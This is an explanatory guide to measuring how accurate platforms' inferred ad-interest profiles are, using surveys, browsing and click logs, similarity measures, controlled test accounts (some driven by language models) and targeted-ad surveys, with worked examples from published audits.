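Giving everyone the same popular labels can be a harder baseline to beat than swapping labels between participants, as the Hungarian figures show. If we shuffled Facebook's music labels among the participants, about 47% would go to someone who rated the genre 5 or more. If we instead gave everyone pop, world music, rock and hip-hop/rap, about (71 + 50 + 48 + 43) ÷ 4 = 53% would. Four labels each is close to Facebook's average of 3.8. So Facebook's labels could contain real information about individuals and still be less precise than the same four genres for everyone. In a real test, researchers should choose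 the popular labels using one group of participants and test them on another, since labels chosen to suit a group will fit that group especially well.

### Popular labels and relevant ones

Base rates could also explain why people gave higher ratings to widely held interests in Caravaca and colleagues' study. Suppose 85% of people with the label "Music" accept it, compared with 40% of those with "Fishing". If 80% of all participants like music and 5% like fishing, lift is about 1.1 for music and 8 for fishing. The fishing label gets much worse ratings but is far more informative about the people who have it.

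The study can't show how often this happens, because participants rated only their own labels, and audience sizes are only a rough guide to base rates.

Popularity may also explain why the study's participants gave higher ratings to the Facebook interests used to target their ads. They gave four or five stars to 61.5% of these interests, compared with 38.6% of all their interests. Caravaca and colleagues conclude that platforms can tell which interests are more relevant and hide this from users. But the interests used in ads also had larger audiences, with a median of 180 million people compared with 50 million for all the interests assigned to participants. Advertisers may have chosen popular subjects that most people would rate highly. Comparing used and unused interests with audiences of similar size would help to separate the two explanations.

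### Is a list of 25 topics a fair rival?

Caravaca and colleagues built their own simple profiles as a benchmark. Their extension collected the websites each person had visited in the previous two months. A model included in Chrome assigned each site up to three topics from its domain name alone, and the researchers kept each person's 25 most frequent topics. Participants gave four or five stars to 46.7% of these topics, compared with 42.0% of LinkedIn's interests, the highest share among the four platforms.

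The comparison favours the platforms in one respect, because they can draw on likes, searches and activity across many devices, while the benchmark used domain names from a single browser. The benchmark did impressively well for such a crude method, though it didn't win on every measure. LinkedIn's interests averaged at least four stars for 22.6% of people, compared with 17.8% for the browsing topics.

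In other respects the comparison favours the benchmark. Its topics, such as "Arts & Entertainment", are broad and so easier to accept. It includes only the subjects with the most evidence, while Facebook's lists, with a median of 317 interests, also include weak guesses.

A short list will also miss more interests. At these rates, 25 topics contain about 12 relevant ones, while 317 Facebook interests contain about 122, along with 195 that people gave three stars or fewer. Many of the 122 may be near-duplicates, so Facebook doesn't necessarily cover ten times as many real interests, but precision alone doesn't measure how many it covers.

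The result supports the researchers' proposal that platforms assign fewer, broader interests, since it shows that a short, simple list can contain a larger share of relevant interests. The result doesn't show that the platforms are worse at inferring interests.

To test that, the lists need to be equally long and equally broad. Picking 25 of someone's Facebook interests at random wouldn't help, because a random sample has the same expected precision as the full list. A fairer comparison could work like this:

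1. Ask participants about a fixed list of broad subjects before they see any labels.
2. Convert every label to one of those subjects and count each subject once, so that "Tennis" and "Wimbledon" together become a single "Sports".
3. Rank the subjects in each list. If the platform doesn't reveal how confident it is, use the number of labels a person has in each subject, or the number of snapshots in which the subject appears.
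4. Calculate precision and recall for the top 5, 10 and 25 subjects in each list. Where someone has fewer than 25, compare the lists at the length of the shorter one.
5. Do the same for a list of the subjects most popular with a separate group of people, which is identical for everyone.

If Facebook's top 25 subjects score as well as the browsing topics, Facebook's low score probably came from the length and detail of its full list. If the popular list scores as well as both, there is no evidence that either method can distinguish one person's broad interests from another's. A platform might still identify specific interests well, such as tennis or jazz, but the researcher would need a second survey with more detailed questions to find out.

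## Comparing profiles with browsing and clicks

Survey answers depend on memory and candour, and few people could list everything they have read in the past three months. Browsing and click logs avoid both problems. A researcher can compare them with an interest profile in five steps:

1. **Collect the logs with consent.** Participants need to know what the software will copy, how far back it will go and when it will stop. In *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's share of the search market, the consent form listed browsing history, Google and YouTube activity and ad preferences. The extension collected a year of past data, checked for updates every two weeks and uninstalled itself on a date given in the form.
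2. **Map websites and labels to one list of categories.** An address such as tennis.com and a label such as "Wimbledon" both have to become "Sports", or something similar, before anyone can compare them.
3. **Choose a time window.** A week of browsing misses seasonal interests, while a year includes many that have faded, so it helps to try several windows. People with very short logs should be left out. Reitinger and colleagues dropped 23 participants who had visited fewer than 100 pages in a week.
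4. **Calculate the overlap** between the categories in the log and those in the profile.
5. **Compare it with a baseline**, such as the overlap between the same profile and another participant's log.

### Three measures of similarity

Precision and recall work for logs as they do for surveys, but many studies report a single similarity score instead. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same profile, which gives equal weight to sport and food, but click on different things:

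| | Sport | Food | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of both users | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Anna's clicks | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Ben's clicks | 90% | 10% | 0% |

**Jaccard overlap** is the number of categories in both lists divided by the number in either. Anna's profile and clicks share one category out of three, so her score is 1/3 = 0.33. The measure ignores the percentages, so Ben's score is 2/2 = 1 even though he hardly ever reads about food.

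**Cosine similarity** takes the percentages into account. If p is a category's share of the profile and q its share of the clicks:

cosine = sum of (p × q) ÷ (√(sum of p²) × √(sum of q²))

For Anna this is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (√0.5 × √0.5) = 0.5. For Ben it is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (√0.5 × √0.82) = 0.78. Identical percentages give 1, and lists with nothing in common give 0.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how much two lists differ, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The researcher first averages the two lists, which for Anna gives 50% sport, 25% food and 25% travel. For each list, they then add up share × log₂(share ÷ average share), skipping any zeros. Anna's profile gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5, and her clicks also give 0.5. The divergence is the mean of the two results, which is 0.5 for Anna and 0.15 for Ben.

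Jaccard overlap is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. If all 25 of someone's browsing topics appeared among 317 Facebook interests, the score would be only 25/317 = 0.08. The other two measures need weights, which most dashboards don't show. A researcher can use the number of labels in each category as weights instead, but ten cycling labels may all have come from one afternoon's reading.

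### Broad categories match more easily

Reitinger and colleagues compared the interests their model inferred from a week of each person's browsing with all the interests Google listed for that person during the same week. Google arranges interests in levels. If the model inferred neuroscience and Google listed genetics, the two would match at the first level (science) and the second (biological science), but not at the third.

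| Level of match | Mean overlap | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 0.81 |
| Second | 63% | 0.31 |
| Third | 41% | 0.13 |
| Exact | 33% | 0.12 |

The same data could therefore support a headline of 88% agreement or one of 33%.

The 33% seems to be the share of browsing interests that Google also listed. The average participant had 110 interests from browsing and 216 from Google. If 33% of the browsing interests matched exactly, there would be about 36 matches and the Jaccard overlap would be 36 ÷ (216 + 110 − 36) = 0.12, as reported. If 33% of Google's interests had matched, the overlap would be about 0.28. If that is right, browsing could explain only about 17% (36/216) of Google's interests.

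High agreement at the first level is probably easy to get. Google gave the label "Shopping" to 97% of participants, so a visit to an online shop would have matched almost anybody's profile. Reitinger and colleagues don't report how well one person's browsing matched another person's profile, so we can't tell how much of the 88% is specific to the individual.

They did compare participants' Google profiles with each other, and most pairs had a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Two strangers' Google profiles usually had more in common than a person's Google profile had with their own browsing. This comparison isn't fair, because the two Google profiles came from the same system, while the browsing list was half as long and came from a model with only three levels, which got even the top-level category wrong about a fifth of the time.

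The right category level for counting a match depends on the claim being tested. A match on "Sports" is too broad to be much use to a company selling tennis rackets, but it might be enough for a regulator asking whether Google has a generally accurate picture of someone. The researcher should choose the main level in advance, publish the results for the other levels too, and calculate a separate baseline for each.

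### How much of a profile can browsing explain?

Bashir and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, asking what share of a person's profile that person's recent activity could account for. They again used the 465 second-level categories of the Open Directory Project. The 15 first-level categories were too coarse, since "Tennis" and "Cooking" need to stay separate, and the third level had 3,178 categories.

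The researchers had sorted the labels by hand because an automatic method made too many mistakes with company names and Pakistani words. To check the result, two of them independently categorised a random 10% of the labels and agreed 93.8% of the time. For websites, they used SimilarWeb, a marketing service that assigns each site to one of 221 categories, and matched those to the 465. SimilarWeb recognised 77% of the 51,541 sites in participants' histories. The researchers checked a sample of its categories and judged 98% correct.

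A company can learn only from the visits it sees, so the researchers used software to visit each site in the browsing histories, along with up to five pages linked from its homepage, and recorded which companies had trackers there. They counted a visit towards a company's profile only if they had found that company's tracker on the site.

For the median participant, browsing explained 30% of the categories in the Google profile, searches explained 41%, and the two together explained 45%. The combined figure is far below the sum of the separate figures, presumably because people search for the same things they read about. Browsing explained at most 9% of the categories in the Facebook profile and almost none of those in the BlueKai and eXelate profiles.

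The study doesn't show that more than half of Google's labels, and nearly all of eXelate's, were baseless. The browsing logs came from one desktop browser, so they contained nothing from phones. The researchers asked for 100 days of history, but a fifth of participants had ten days or less, perhaps because they had cleared the rest. Most people's search history covered only 30 to 40 days. Facebook can also use likes, and data brokers can use loyalty card data. Because the researchers categorised whole sites, time in a Facebook cycling group would count only as a visit to a social network.

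A label that browsing explains can also be wrong, since people often look things up for somebody else. The study's ratings suggest that the share of labels explained by browsing is a poor measure of accuracy. Participants found Google's labels no more relevant than eXelate's, although their activity explained 45% of Google's labels and almost none of eXelate's. The shares are better evidence of where labels come from. Google seems to rely more on recent web activity than the others do, or to delete old interests sooner. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the researchers don't report how much of a profile another participant's browsing would have explained.

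### Declared interests and clicks in a news app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an October 2026 audit by Woojin Park of Korea University, used a mobile news app's internal logs from January to June 2026. The logs contained 1,583 user profiles, 17,512 clicks and 95,143 recommended items. Users had chosen their favourite categories and news sources themselves, so the audit compares clicks with declared interests and does not test ad inferences. It is still useful here because declared interests and clicks are the two most common standards for judging an inferred profile, and the audit shows how well they agree.

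Park could compare declared interests with clicks for 698 users. Of these, 77.2% had declared an interest in the category they clicked most. But the mean Jaccard overlap between all of a user's declared categories and the three they clicked most was only 0.23.

Both figures are correct. Someone who declares ten interests and reads mainly about three of them will have their favourite category on the list, but their Jaccard overlap will be 3/10 = 0.3. Short histories lower the score further, since a person with two clicks can't have three top categories. The mean overlap was 0.30 among users with at least five clicks and 0.31 among those with at least ten.

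Park also calculated what chance would produce:

| | Top category declared | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| User's own declared interests | 77.2% | 0.23 |
| Another user's declared interests | 61.5% | 0.16 |
| Random set of the same size, weighted by popularity | 54.8% | 0.14 |

A stranger's declared interests would have included a user's favourite category 61.5% of the time. A single category received 69% of all clicks, which helps explain this high rate. Users' own declared interests did clearly better, but they closed only about two-fifths of the gap between 61.5% and 100%.

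The app also stored category weights that each user could adjust. The mean cosine similarity between these weights and users' clicks was 0.45, and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.58. For individual publishers, cosine similarity was only 0.08. There are far more publishers than categories, so the lower similarity partly reflects the finer level of detail, as in the Google data.

If people's declared interests overlap with their clicks by only 0.23, a platform whose inferred interests overlap with clicks equally little is not necessarily bad at inference. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from one app with one set of categories. The app also kept only each user's current choices, which some people may have changed after reading something new.

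The audit also compared clicks with recommendations. For 11,440 clicks, the app had a list of articles it had recommended to that user on the same day, and the clicked article was on that list 11.29% of the time. It would have been on a list of the same length, drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, 9.13% of the time, a difference of 2.16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 4.37). A list of the articles most often recommended to other people would have included it 9.52% of the time, so personalisation seems to have added little.

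The top of the list did better. The first five recommendations contained the clicked article 4.99% of the time, 1.47 times the expected 3.41%.

This doesn't prove that the recommendations were poor, because most clicks came from other parts of the app, with 65% from headline sections and 14% from category tabs. The logs don't show whether a recommended article ever appeared on the user's screen, or whether the app made the list before or after the click. They record that someone opened an article, but not whether they read it.

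In the audit, users' clicks looked much less varied than their recommendations, but users also had far fewer clicks, and a short list can't cover many subjects. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with random samples of the same number of recommendations. Before this adjustment, the average gap in entropy, a measure of how evenly items are spread across categories, was 0.288. After it, the gap was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks, with clicks still somewhat more concentrated on a few categories than recommendations were. Anyone comparing a profile of 300 labels with a log of 20 clicks can make the same adjustment.

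### Testing on later behaviour

A profile built from clicks will agree with those clicks even if it poorly describes what the person wants. The browsing comparisons above have this weakness because they used activity from before or around the time the researchers copied the profile. They can suggest how a label arose, but they don't test whether it predicts anything.

The remedy is to save the profile on one date and test it against later behaviour. A researcher could save profiles on 1 March, ignore the next two weeks and then collect a month of clicks. The gap stops a single burst of activity, such as planning a holiday, from affecting both the profile and the clicks.

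The test needs two baselines, a stranger's profile and a list of the categories the person clicked most in February. Suppose 60% of the person's later clicks fall in categories from their own profile, compared with 35% for the stranger's profile and 62% for the February list. The platform has then learned something about this person, but no more than anyone could learn by counting their February clicks.

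Park tested whether a model could use 320 people's behaviour and recommendations from January to March to predict whose declared interests would fit their clicks worst between April and June. Given one person with a large mismatch and one with a small mismatch, the model would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the mismatch is partly a stable feature of how people use the app. The test doesn't show that an earlier profile predicts later clicks, because the app had no dated copies of its profiles.

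Comparing a profile with later clicks doesn't remove all the circularity, because the profile can influence those clicks. If a platform infers in March that someone likes cycling, it may show them cycling posts in April, and they may click on some because those are the posts in front of them.

### Recording or randomising what people see

People can only click on what they are shown. Suppose a feed contains 100 cycling posts and 10 gardening posts, and the user clicks on 10 cycling posts and 4 gardening posts. They prefer cycling if we count clicks, but gardening if we compare click rates, which are 10% for cycling and 40% for gardening.

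Recording exposure makes the second calculation possible, but the rate can also mislead. The platform may have shown only the ten gardening posts it predicted would appeal most. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains that a recommender's earlier estimate of an item's appeal affects whether the platform shows it, where and to whom. An item's click rate therefore reflects both its appeal and the platform's earlier estimate of that appeal.

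Whether someone clicks on an item also depends on what appears alongside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a test for this. The researchers picked 25 items at random and created two versions of the data. In one, the 25 appeared only next to the most popular fifth of items, and in the other only next to the least popular fifth. A model that had learned what users really liked should value the 25 equally in both. A test of interest profiles could similarly check whether someone still seems interested in gardening when the competing posts are good.

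The stronger remedy is to choose at random what people see. *Grounding Language Models* uses two examples. The website Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article and picture, so any difference in clicks came from the wording. KuaiRand is a collection of viewing logs from a video app that inserted some videos into people's feeds at random. Comparing two inserted videos of similar length, seen by the same user on the same day, removes most of the recommender's effect. Some remains because the viewing history that a model uses to make its predictions still comes from the ordinary feed.

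An interest profile could be tested by inserting a few posts from randomly chosen categories, some on the person's profile and some not, and comparing the click rates. Only the platform can do this in its own feed. An outside researcher working with ordinary logs should at least record each item's position and what appeared around it, and should describe the result as agreement between the profile and clicks on what the platform chose to show.

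### Do 188 shared labels rule out biased answers?

Researchers can also use browsing logs to check whether people answered a survey honestly. Caravaca and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the 188 platform labels that matched their browsing topics with their ratings of the other labels. They argue that the two sets of ratings would have been more alike if people had answered dishonestly.

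This is good evidence against one kind of bad data. People who clicked stars at random would not have given higher ratings to subjects they read about. Besides the denial of a few embarrassing interests, two other biases could survive the check:

- If everybody was too harsh and took a star off every label, the 188 would still come out ahead, but the platforms' overall scores would be too low.
- People may have remembered visiting certain sites and given those subjects extra stars, whether or not they cared about them.

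The gap could also have other explanations. A platform label had to match one of the broad browsing topics to be among the 188, so these labels were probably broader than the rest. Participants also rated popular labels higher in general.

Participants gave four or five stars to just under half of their browsing topics, so basing a topic on browsing doesn't guarantee a high rating. A topic that both the browsing list and a platform picked out may be more likely to be a real interest than one that only one method found.

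The sample was also small, at about 0.4% of the 45,310 ratings, and it did not include LinkedIn. A stronger check would take labels with similar audiences from each person's profile and compare those supported by browsing with those that are not. For embarrassing subjects, researchers could compare the most frequent visitors to gossip sites with people who never visit them. If both groups rate "celebrity gossip" equally low, the frequent visitors are either denying the interest or disowning it, and a follow-up question might show which.

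### Purchases as the standard

Purchases are stronger evidence of what people want than clicks are, because they cost money. In *Predicting Purchase Behaviors from Social Media* (2013), Zhang and Pennacchiotti, who worked at eBay, studied 13,619 users who had connected their Facebook accounts in the summer of 2012. They compared the pages these users had liked with 628,753 purchases in 35 categories. Some Facebook information was significantly related to what people bought.

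People's purchases were concentrated in far fewer categories than their Facebook likes. On average, more than half of a person's purchases came from their favourite category and about 85% from their top three. The favourite category of Facebook page accounted for only 19% of likes. A long list of interests will therefore always look inaccurate when compared with purchases, because many people like bands, films and football clubs without buying anything connected with them.

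Base rates matter here too, because five categories accounted for over half of all purchases. A system that predicted the same popular categories for everyone would do fairly well. About 70% of women and 45% of men bought clothing, shoes or accessories. The sample was 60% women, so predicting this category for everyone would be right about 60% of the time, and predicting it only for women would be right about 70% of the time. Among women, an interest label such as "fashion" has to be right more than about 70% of the time to add anything to knowing their gender.

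The study used page likes, which people choose, rather than the interests Facebook had inferred. The purchases also dated from January to August, so some came before the Facebook data. For example, a person may have bought a phone in February and liked the manufacturer's page in May.

A direct test of inferred interests looks feasible. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), 5,027 people agreed to share their purchase histories, covering 1,850,717 purchases, or about 370 each. Every record had a date, a product category and a code linking it to the person's survey answers. Researchers could ask similar volunteers for a copy of their ad profile and then track what they bought. They would need to account for gifts and shared family accounts.

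For expensive or rare products, there may be too few purchases to analyse. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (2012), Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues compared possible substitutes for purchase data in dozens of experiments within individual ad campaigns. They concluded that judging campaigns by clicks "seems wrongheaded" and that visits to a well-chosen page of the advertiser's site were a good substitute. All four researchers had ties to m6d, an advertising company, and they evaluated campaigns, not profiles. Still, a visit to a cruise company's booking page is probably better evidence of an interest in cruises than a click on an ad, and far more common than a sale. Platforms often learn about such visits through their tracking pixels, so a tester should count only those made after copying the profile.

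## Using test accounts with known behaviour

Browsing logs are incomplete, so they leave the origin of many labels uncertain. To investigate where labels come from, researchers can create test accounts and use them only in planned ways. If they scroll through a cycling page on some accounts but not on otherwise identical ones, and only the first group gets the label "Cycling", the scrolling probably caused it. Surveys can't provide this information because people don't know which of their thousands of actions led to a label.

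A test account can show whether a label follows from what the researchers did, but it has no interests of its own, so it can't show whether real people like the subjects in their profiles. It also lacks the friends, purchases and years of history that a platform can use to profile a real user.

### Setting up the accounts

The basic design has five steps:

1. **Create the accounts in the same way.** For *Echoes of Privacy*, a study of voice assistants, the researchers used a new phone number for each account, reset the device before logging in, and connected every device through the same internet address. X makes new users choose at least three interests, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), so on X every account should start with the same three.
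2. **Wait, then copy the profile.** Platforms can label accounts that nobody has used. When the *Echoes of Privacy* researchers left 200 new Google accounts alone for a week, Google labelled 195 of them as homeowners and 194 as having a moderately high income. A tester who had skipped this step and played the part of a homeowner would have recorded a success.
3. **Assign accounts to the script or the control group at random.** Control accounts go through the same sign-up and log in at the same times, but skip the action under test.
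4. **Run the script.** The *Echoes of Privacy* researchers recorded their questions in advance, so every account "asked" them in the same voice.
5. **Copy the profile repeatedly.** In that study, labels took an average of 18 days to appear after spoken questions to Google Assistant, but about two days after the same questions on the web. A tester who stopped after a week would have concluded that spoken questions had almost no effect.

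The effect of an action is the share of accounts that get the label after it, minus the share of control accounts that get the label without it. Suppose researchers scroll through a cycling page on 20 accounts, and 12 of them get the label, as do 3 of 20 controls. The effect is 60% − 15% = 45 percentage points. With only one account of each kind, there would be about a 51% chance (0.6 × 0.85) that the scrolling account got the label and the control didn't, so the researchers could easily miss a large effect.

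### Fourteen Facebook accounts

Sabir, Lafontaine and Das used this approach on Facebook in *Analyzing the Impact and Accuracy of Facebook Activity on Facebook's Ad-Interest Inference Process*. They created 14 accounts, controlled each one's demographic details and behaviour, and tracked the interests that Facebook listed. According to *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, a release from the researchers' university, NC State, 33.22% of the inferred interests were inaccurate or irrelevant. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to infer an interest.

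Social Media Today's *So how accurate are Facebook’s ad targeting options anyway?* quotes two of the paper's examples. After the researchers commented negatively on a Harry Potter page, Facebook listed Harry Potter and the actor Daniel Radcliffe as interests. After they visited the page of Apple, the technology company, Facebook listed the fruit as an interest.

The researchers judged whether a label was wrong by comparing it with the activities they had planned, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Interest Category Targeting Up To 33% Inaccurate, Research Finds*. Search Engine Land describes this as a qualitative judgement. The label "apples" is easy to judge, but "Daniel Radcliffe" is harder because he would be a reasonable guess for a Harry Potter fan, even if the account had never been used to look at anything about him.

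In the second part of the study, Sabir and colleagues had users judge their own interest profiles. They recruited 146 people from the United States, Europe and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A browser extension collected the participants' Facebook interests and asked how accurate and relevant those interests were. Participants said that 29.3% of the interests did not interest them. About two-thirds had never looked at their interest profile before.

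The similarity between the two figures is weak evidence that the first result applies to real users, although the researchers saw the figures as comparable. The first figure measures how well labels match a script, while the second measures how well they match what people say about their interests. The first also depends on the mix of actions in the script. Suppose 10% of labels from likes are wrong and 60% of labels from scrolling are. If half the labels come from scrolling and the rest from likes, 35% of all labels will be wrong, but if only a fifth come from scrolling, 20% will be. Researchers could therefore change the error rate substantially by rewriting the script, even if Facebook changed nothing.

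The examples of how Facebook went wrong are more useful than the 33% figure, and so is a finding about Facebook's explanations for its labels. Sabir and colleagues knew the accounts' history, so they could compare these explanations with what they had actually done. They found the explanations too general and sometimes misleading. Testers who rely on a platform's stated reason for a label may therefore trace the label to the wrong action.

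### Two tests of Amazon's Alexa

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Amazon infers interests from what people do with its Echo speakers. The researchers created nine personas (invented users), each with one main interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. Each persona had its own Amazon account, speaker and internet address. The researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps in the persona's category, then used a computer voice to speak the sample commands listed for each app. A tenth account, the control, had a speaker but no apps.

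They asked Amazon for each account's data three times: 3 days after installing the apps, then 8 and 31 days after using them. Amazon took about 12 days to respond. It returned interests for only three of the nine personas:

| Persona | After installation | First request after use | Second request after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health & Fitness | Electronics; DIY & Tools | DIY & Tools | File missing |
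| Fashion & Style | None | Beauty & Personal Care; Fashion; Video Entertainment | Fashion; Video Entertainment |
| Smart Home | None | Electronics; DIY & Tools; Home & Kitchen | Pet Supplies; DIY & Tools; Home & Kitchen |

Some labels clearly fit, such as "Fashion" for the fashion persona and "Home & Kitchen" for the smart-home persona. The smart-home persona's "Pet Supplies" label is odd, especially since the persona that used 50 pet apps got no labels. With only one account per persona, we can't tell whether something in the smart-home script caused that label or it appeared by chance.

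The last request is also hard to interpret because Amazon left out the advertising-interest files for five accounts, including the control, and did not supply them when the researchers asked again. Amazon may have removed the health persona's earlier label, or kept it and sent an incomplete export. An empty list also doesn't prove that nobody had learned anything about a persona, because advertisers bid significantly more to reach five of the personas with no listed interests than to reach the control.

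The later experiments in *Echoes of Privacy* used ten accounts for each of seven interests. Asking Alexa general questions about a subject never led to a label, but commands such as adding a product to a shopping list always led to the intended label, after 7.7 days on average. Amazon therefore seems to treat shopping commands, but not general questions, as evidence of interest, which may be why so few of the earlier personas got labels.

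This 100% is the share of accounts that received the intended label, which is a form of recall. Wrong labels on the same account would not reduce it, so Amazon's profiles could still contain mistakes. Sabir and colleagues measured the share of labels that were wrong, which is one minus precision. *Echoes of Privacy* also chose its seven interests from labels that Amazon had already given to members of the research team, so the experiment could not find interests that Amazon never detects.

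### When the same visits produce different labels

*Your Interests According to Google* (Degeling and Herrmann, 2016) shows why a test needs several identical accounts. Degeling and Herrmann took lists of links that 506 people had posted on Reddit, a discussion website. For each person, they opened the links in an automated browser with no previous history, then copied the interests Google had inferred, about 16 per person. Google then showed these interests even to people who weren't logged in, but it stopped in July 2015, so nobody can now repeat the study in the same way.

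When the researchers opened the front page of the magazine Wired in several browsers at once, Google assigned an interest in computers and electronics every time. It also added up to two other interests, which varied between browsers. Since the page and the time were the same, the researchers suggest two other possible causes for the differences. Websites sell their ad space in auctions, so Google's ads may appear on one visit but not the next. Google may also have added interests it had assigned to other people who had read the same page.

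Three months later, the researchers opened all the links again, and the new profiles had only a 58% overlap with the old ones. Part of this change probably came from the many news sites on the lists, whose pages are updated constantly. As a baseline, the repeat visits produced an average of 1.29 new categories of interest with no pages added, compared with 1.90 when the researchers added 25 random pages to each list. The effect of the added pages is therefore less clear than the 1.90 alone would suggest.

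In 2024, *Echoes of Privacy* played the same questions to Google Assistant on ten identical accounts, and seven got the label "Married" while three did not. The average success rate for four labels also fell from 80% in spring 2023 to 20% in summer 2024 (or 25%, if we average the separate figures for each label). A result from test accounts can therefore go out of date in little more than a year.

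### A control for each kind of error

Each of the errors in these experiments needs a different comparison:

| Error | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attention taken for liking | Scrolling through a Facebook page created an interest | On the same page, scroll on some accounts and click "like" on others; controls never open it |
| Dislike taken for interest | A negative comment was followed by a Harry Potter label | Post a positive comment, a negative comment or none, after the same time on the page |
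| Confusion between names | Apple the company became apple the fruit | Visit a similar company whose name has only one meaning |
| Labels borrowed from similar users | Google may have used other readers' interests | Visit pages with the same content but different audiences |
| Random variation | Wired's front page led to varying interests | Run the same script on many accounts at once |
| Default labels | Google labelled unused accounts as homeowners | Leave some accounts unused |

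The Harry Potter example shows why a test of how Facebook treats dislike has to include accounts that don't comment. Scrolling alone can create a label, so Facebook may have inferred the interest from the visit and ignored the comment. If accounts that comment positively, comment negatively or don't comment all get the label equally often, the comments made no difference. If accounts that comment negatively get the label more often than accounts that don't comment, Facebook is counting dislike as interest.

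Borrowed labels are the hardest to isolate, and Degeling and Herrmann suggested them only as a possible explanation. Researchers can't control who else reads a public page, but on a social network they could connect some accounts to friends with a known interest in jazz and leave matched accounts without friends. They would use both groups of accounts in the same way. The friends would have to be other test accounts or people who had agreed to take part. If only the connected accounts got the label "Jazz", it would have come from the friends.

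A label based only on viewing can be right, since many people who scroll through a cycling page do like cycling. A test account can't show how often such labels are right. To find out, researchers would need to ask real users about labels that came from viewing and compare their answers with those for labels that came from likes.

### Accounts controlled by language models

Several recent audits use test accounts, though they mostly record the posts, videos or ads a platform shows rather than the interest labels it assigns. Their methods would also work for testing labels.

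*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) trained TikTok accounts in December 2025 by searching for a subject such as skincare, then playing every matching video to the end, liking it and saving it. It used pairs of accounts, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, to separate the effect of age from that of interests. Such strong signals make the platform likely to detect an interest, but they can't show how it treats a brief glance.

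*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) adds a check after training. The researchers gave each of 25 accounts a political leaning, then looked at about 60 recommended videos per account to check whether the recommendations reflected it. They retrained accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. This is sensible for studying what happens after a platform has inferred someone's politics, but a test of the inference itself should count those failures rather than remove them.

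Fixed scripts can also be unrealistically simple. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) instead used a language model to predict how the account's user would respond to a video, based on information such as its description and transcript. The researchers also checked their set-up against bot detectors. If a platform recognises a test account as fake, it may profile it differently from a real user's account. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that, for this reason, researchers often hide that their accounts are fake.

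*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these designs. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts on X for November 2024, with 80 for each of 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read each post and choose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each persona, 20 accounts served as a baseline. Three other groups of 20 followed the same instructions but had a different apparent location, age or gender.

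On average across personas, these changes made little difference to the posts X showed. But for individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. Someone testing interest labels should therefore report results for each persona separately, because an action that creates a label for one kind of user may not create it for another.

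Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's biases cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That argument works for comparisons between groups, but it wouldn't make a persona behave like a real cycling fan. Accounts with the same instructions can also act differently, because once X shows them different posts, the model responds differently and their histories diverge. A tester who wants to know whether scrolling creates a label should therefore use a fixed script. A language model is more useful for testing whether a platform can recognise a cycling fan from a varied mixture of likes, follows and ignored posts.

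## Checking advertisers' audiences and demographic labels

An advertiser who pays to reach "cyclists" reaches real people, and can ask them whether they cycle. This test doesn't require access to anyone's profile:

1. Set up an ad whose audience is everyone with a certain label.
2. Make the ad an invitation to a short survey, and give each audience its own link, so the answers show which label brought each person.
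3. Ask respondents whether they have the trait.
4. Divide the number who have it by the number who answered.

The test measures the label's precision among the people who responded. It can't measure recall if the only ad is targeted at people labelled as cyclists, because cyclists without the label never see it.

The main studies of this kind tested demographic labels, such as age, more often than interests. This makes them a good check on the method, because people know how old they are. If someone's survey answer doesn't match the platform's age label, the answer is false, the label is wrong or the tester has matched the wrong records. With a label like "interested in cars", the person and the platform could also mean different things by the phrase.

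### Twenty ads on Facebook

Sances (2019), in *Missing the Target?*, ran six surveys of Americans between October 2016 and February 2018, recruiting respondents through 20 targeted Facebook ads. Most of the ads offered a chance to win a gift card. About 21,900 clicks produced 3,952 respondents, at roughly $3.40 each.

| Target | Respondents | Share who matched |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or over | 551 | 99.8% |
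| Five cities (six ads) | 128 to 974 per ad | 93.0% to 98.5% |
| Very liberal | 34 | 97.1% |
| 1,244 Illinois zip codes | 1,035 | 96.8% |
| White | 176 | 92.6% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 78 | 91.0% |
| Atlanta | 124 | 81.5% |
| Liberal | 34 | 79.4% |
| 40 Miami zip codes (one ad each) | 51 | 78.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 350 | 73.7% |
| No bachelor's degree | 283 | 67.8% |
| Democrat | 493 | 58.8% |
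| 12 Memphis zip codes | 243 | 44.0% |
| Donates to liberal causes | 44 | 38.6% |
| Black | 547 | 23.4% |

Sances thinks the labels were accurate when Facebook took them from what users had entered, such as a date of birth, and inaccurate when it predicted them from activity or bought them from another company. Location labels were also more accurate for large areas than for small ones, perhaps because people enter their city but Facebook has to estimate their zip code.

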